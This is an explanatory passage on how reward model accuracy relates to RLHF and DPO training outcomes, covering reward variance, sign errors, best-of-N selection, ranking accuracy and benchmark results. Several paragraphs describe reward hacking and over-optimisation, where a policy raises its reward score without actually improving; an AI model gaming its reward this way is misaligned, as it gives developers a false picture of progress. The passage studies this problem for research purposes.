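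Training a policy with a reward model that gets every sign right can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every sign wrong. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response clearly above all the others, even if it orders the rest as badly as possible.

For the experiment, they fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and the rest between responses from other models. They made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking the gaps between rewards without changing their order. Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes the variance, so they first put every reward model on the same scale.

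| Training pairs from the policy itself | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.54 with accuracy on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83.

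The difference between 0.71 and 0.20 comes entirely from the squeezed model. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so they predict the models' gains equally well. (The published correlations imply a value of 0.6 for both.) The experiment shows that ranking responses perfectly isn't sufficient, because training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on some less accurate models did, but it doesn't show that variance is a better guide than accuracy for reward models people actually train.

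A reward model that speeds up early training can still do worse later. For roughly the first two epochs, optimising a trained reward model worked better than optimising the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models than when it was optimised directly, and sometimes it fell.

### Errors that speed up learning

A wrong reward can even help. In the simplest setting Shang and colleagues analyse, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, which makes the response more likely as it increases. Training raises this number at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

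Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best response's logit grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.37, about 26 times as fast, so the mediocre response crowds out the best one. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.98, the best response's logit grows at 0.020, and the mediocre one's shrinks.

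Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. Other errors make little difference. Training usually makes responses that score below the policy's average less likely, so the exact order of these responses hardly matters.

### Pairs unlike those in the test set

Accuracy is averaged over the pairs in a test set, but optimisation changes which responses the policy produces, so a mistake that is rare in the test set can become common.

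Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is bad but scores 5 points above all the others, whose scores are nearly equal and in the right order. Two random responses include the bad one 0.2% of the time, so pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling returns the bad response 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the bad response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and produces it 96% of the time.

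A real policy may stop well short of that. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on initially improbable responses have a negligible effect for a while, because a response's probability grows in proportion to its current value. But how improbable a response must be at the start depends exponentially on the length of training, so the guarantee is useful mainly for short runs.

In a milder case from the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on other models' responses had the highest accuracy of the five on such responses (76.2%) and the lowest on the policy's own (58.7%). They report that training the policy with such reward models worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the policy earns a higher reward without getting better. A developer who tested only on other models' responses would have chosen the wrong reward model.

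Wen and colleagues found, however, that drawing test responses from the policy's starting model didn't consistently improve the prediction. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative test pairs for PPO paired a top-ranked response with a middling one, while those for best-of-N sampling paired a middling response with a poor one. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N sampling does, so that it mostly chooses among good responses.

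The same problem can appear without any training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses to each prompt and used reward models to choose among increasing numbers of them. On coding problems, many reward models made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well. One way to detect this is to score the chosen responses with a second reward model not used in the optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the difference between the two scores as the degree of over-optimisation.

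### What a right sign means in DPO

In direct preference optimisation, a right sign means only that the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are higher under the policy than under the reference model. Which response the policy is more likely to write also depends on those odds under the reference model. Wills and colleagues call the share of right signs "contextual preference accuracy".

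On the tides pair at β = 0.1, the DPO policy that minimises the expected loss multiplies the odds of the short answer over the long one by about 4,800. If the reference model was 22,000 times as likely to write the long answer as the short one, the policy is still 4.6 times as likely to write the long one. Ratios this large are not unusual, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens.

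In 2024, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured "ranking accuracy", which is how often a trained policy gives the preferred response of a pair a higher probability than the other. Most models scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models of the time scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length.

When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest validation loss under DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The paper's explanation is that if the reference model's log-odds favour the worse response by c, the ranking flips only once the DPO loss on that pair falls to ln(1 + e^(−βc)). Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.31 for c = 10 and to 0.007 for c = 50. Training can therefore give every pair an implicit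 reward margin of the right sign, and bring the loss well below 0.693, before any of these rankings flips.

Some of the low ranking accuracy that the paper treats as a flaw in the method is an intended effect of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy favouring whichever response the reference model favours, unless raters' preferences are strong enough to outweigh the reference model's odds. The penalty doesn't explain all of the low accuracy, because the paper calculates that perfectly trained versions of the four models would typically reach 93% to 99%. Those figures may be too high, though, because the calculation treated raters' preference as almost certain whenever all the raters of a pair agreed, which lets the ideal policy overcome nearly any odds from the reference model.

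Ranking accuracy also rose with the win rate only early in training. Once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling.

### How often reward models get the sign right

Reported accuracies depend heavily on the test pairs. One 8-billion-parameter reward model from *RewardBench 2* scored 88.9% on the original RewardBench, whose pairs often have an obvious winner, but only 63.2% on human votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment agreed with more than 63.5% of these votes.

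The votes come from Frick and colleagues, who collected 16,038 comparisons between strong language models from 6,120 people and left out ties when measuring accuracy. They also tested whether reward models score a correct answer above an incorrect one from the same language model. The best reward model scored 69% on average over five subjects but only 59% on difficult science questions. A baseline that uses only length averaged 46%.

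More recent models still misrank some pairs. On the personal preferences collected by Ma and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% depending on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which tops the published *RewardBench 2* results with 84.1%, scored between 67% and 72%. Human annotators clearly separated the responses, rating the preferred ones about 4.9 out of 5 for how well they met the user's wishes and the others about 1.5. But the annotators had a list of those wishes and the models didn't, which explains much of the models' shortfall.

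It is harder to say whether 63% on Chatbot Arena votes is poor. Each comparison has a single vote, so the data don't show how often a second person would have agreed. Even if they did, the rate of agreement between people would be a low standard for the sign, because a reward model can exceed it. On a pair with η = 0.7, two random raters agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, while a model with the right sign agrees with a rater 70% of the time. If every pair were split 70 to 30, a model that matched the human agreement rate of 58% would have the wrong sign on 30% of pairs.

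### What a wrong sign costs

Accuracy is still worth measuring, partly because it requires little compute. The *RewardBench 2* test takes about 8 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, whereas each of the paper's PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

A wrong sign is also harder to repair than a gap of the wrong size. If all the gaps are too small or too large, a developer can rescale the rewards or change β. No positive rescaling fixes a wrong sign, and at any β the best policy moves the odds on that pair in the wrong direction. High reward variance doesn't fix it either. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, one public reward model had the highest variance for every language model they tried. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own reward, but didn't produce larger gains in true reward because the model was inaccurate.

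A reward model that gets most signs wrong can make the policy worse. The worst flipped-label model in the PPO experiment, which chose the right response only 6.1% of the time, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found something similar with reward models that judge how AI agents handle private information. Before training, these models matched human preferences on only 43% to 52% of 200 test pairs, and using one of them as the reward made the policy worse. Training the reward models raised their accuracy by 29 to 34 points, to as much as 83%.

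Some wrong signs help or do no harm, and Shang and colleagues adjust the accuracy measure to allow for them. Their version does not penalize a wrong ranking if every response that should have lost still scores below the policy's average. Like ordinary accuracy, it checks only the order of scores, but it also depends on the policy that the reward model will train. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, so a developer choosing between two decent reward models may still have to train a policy with each.
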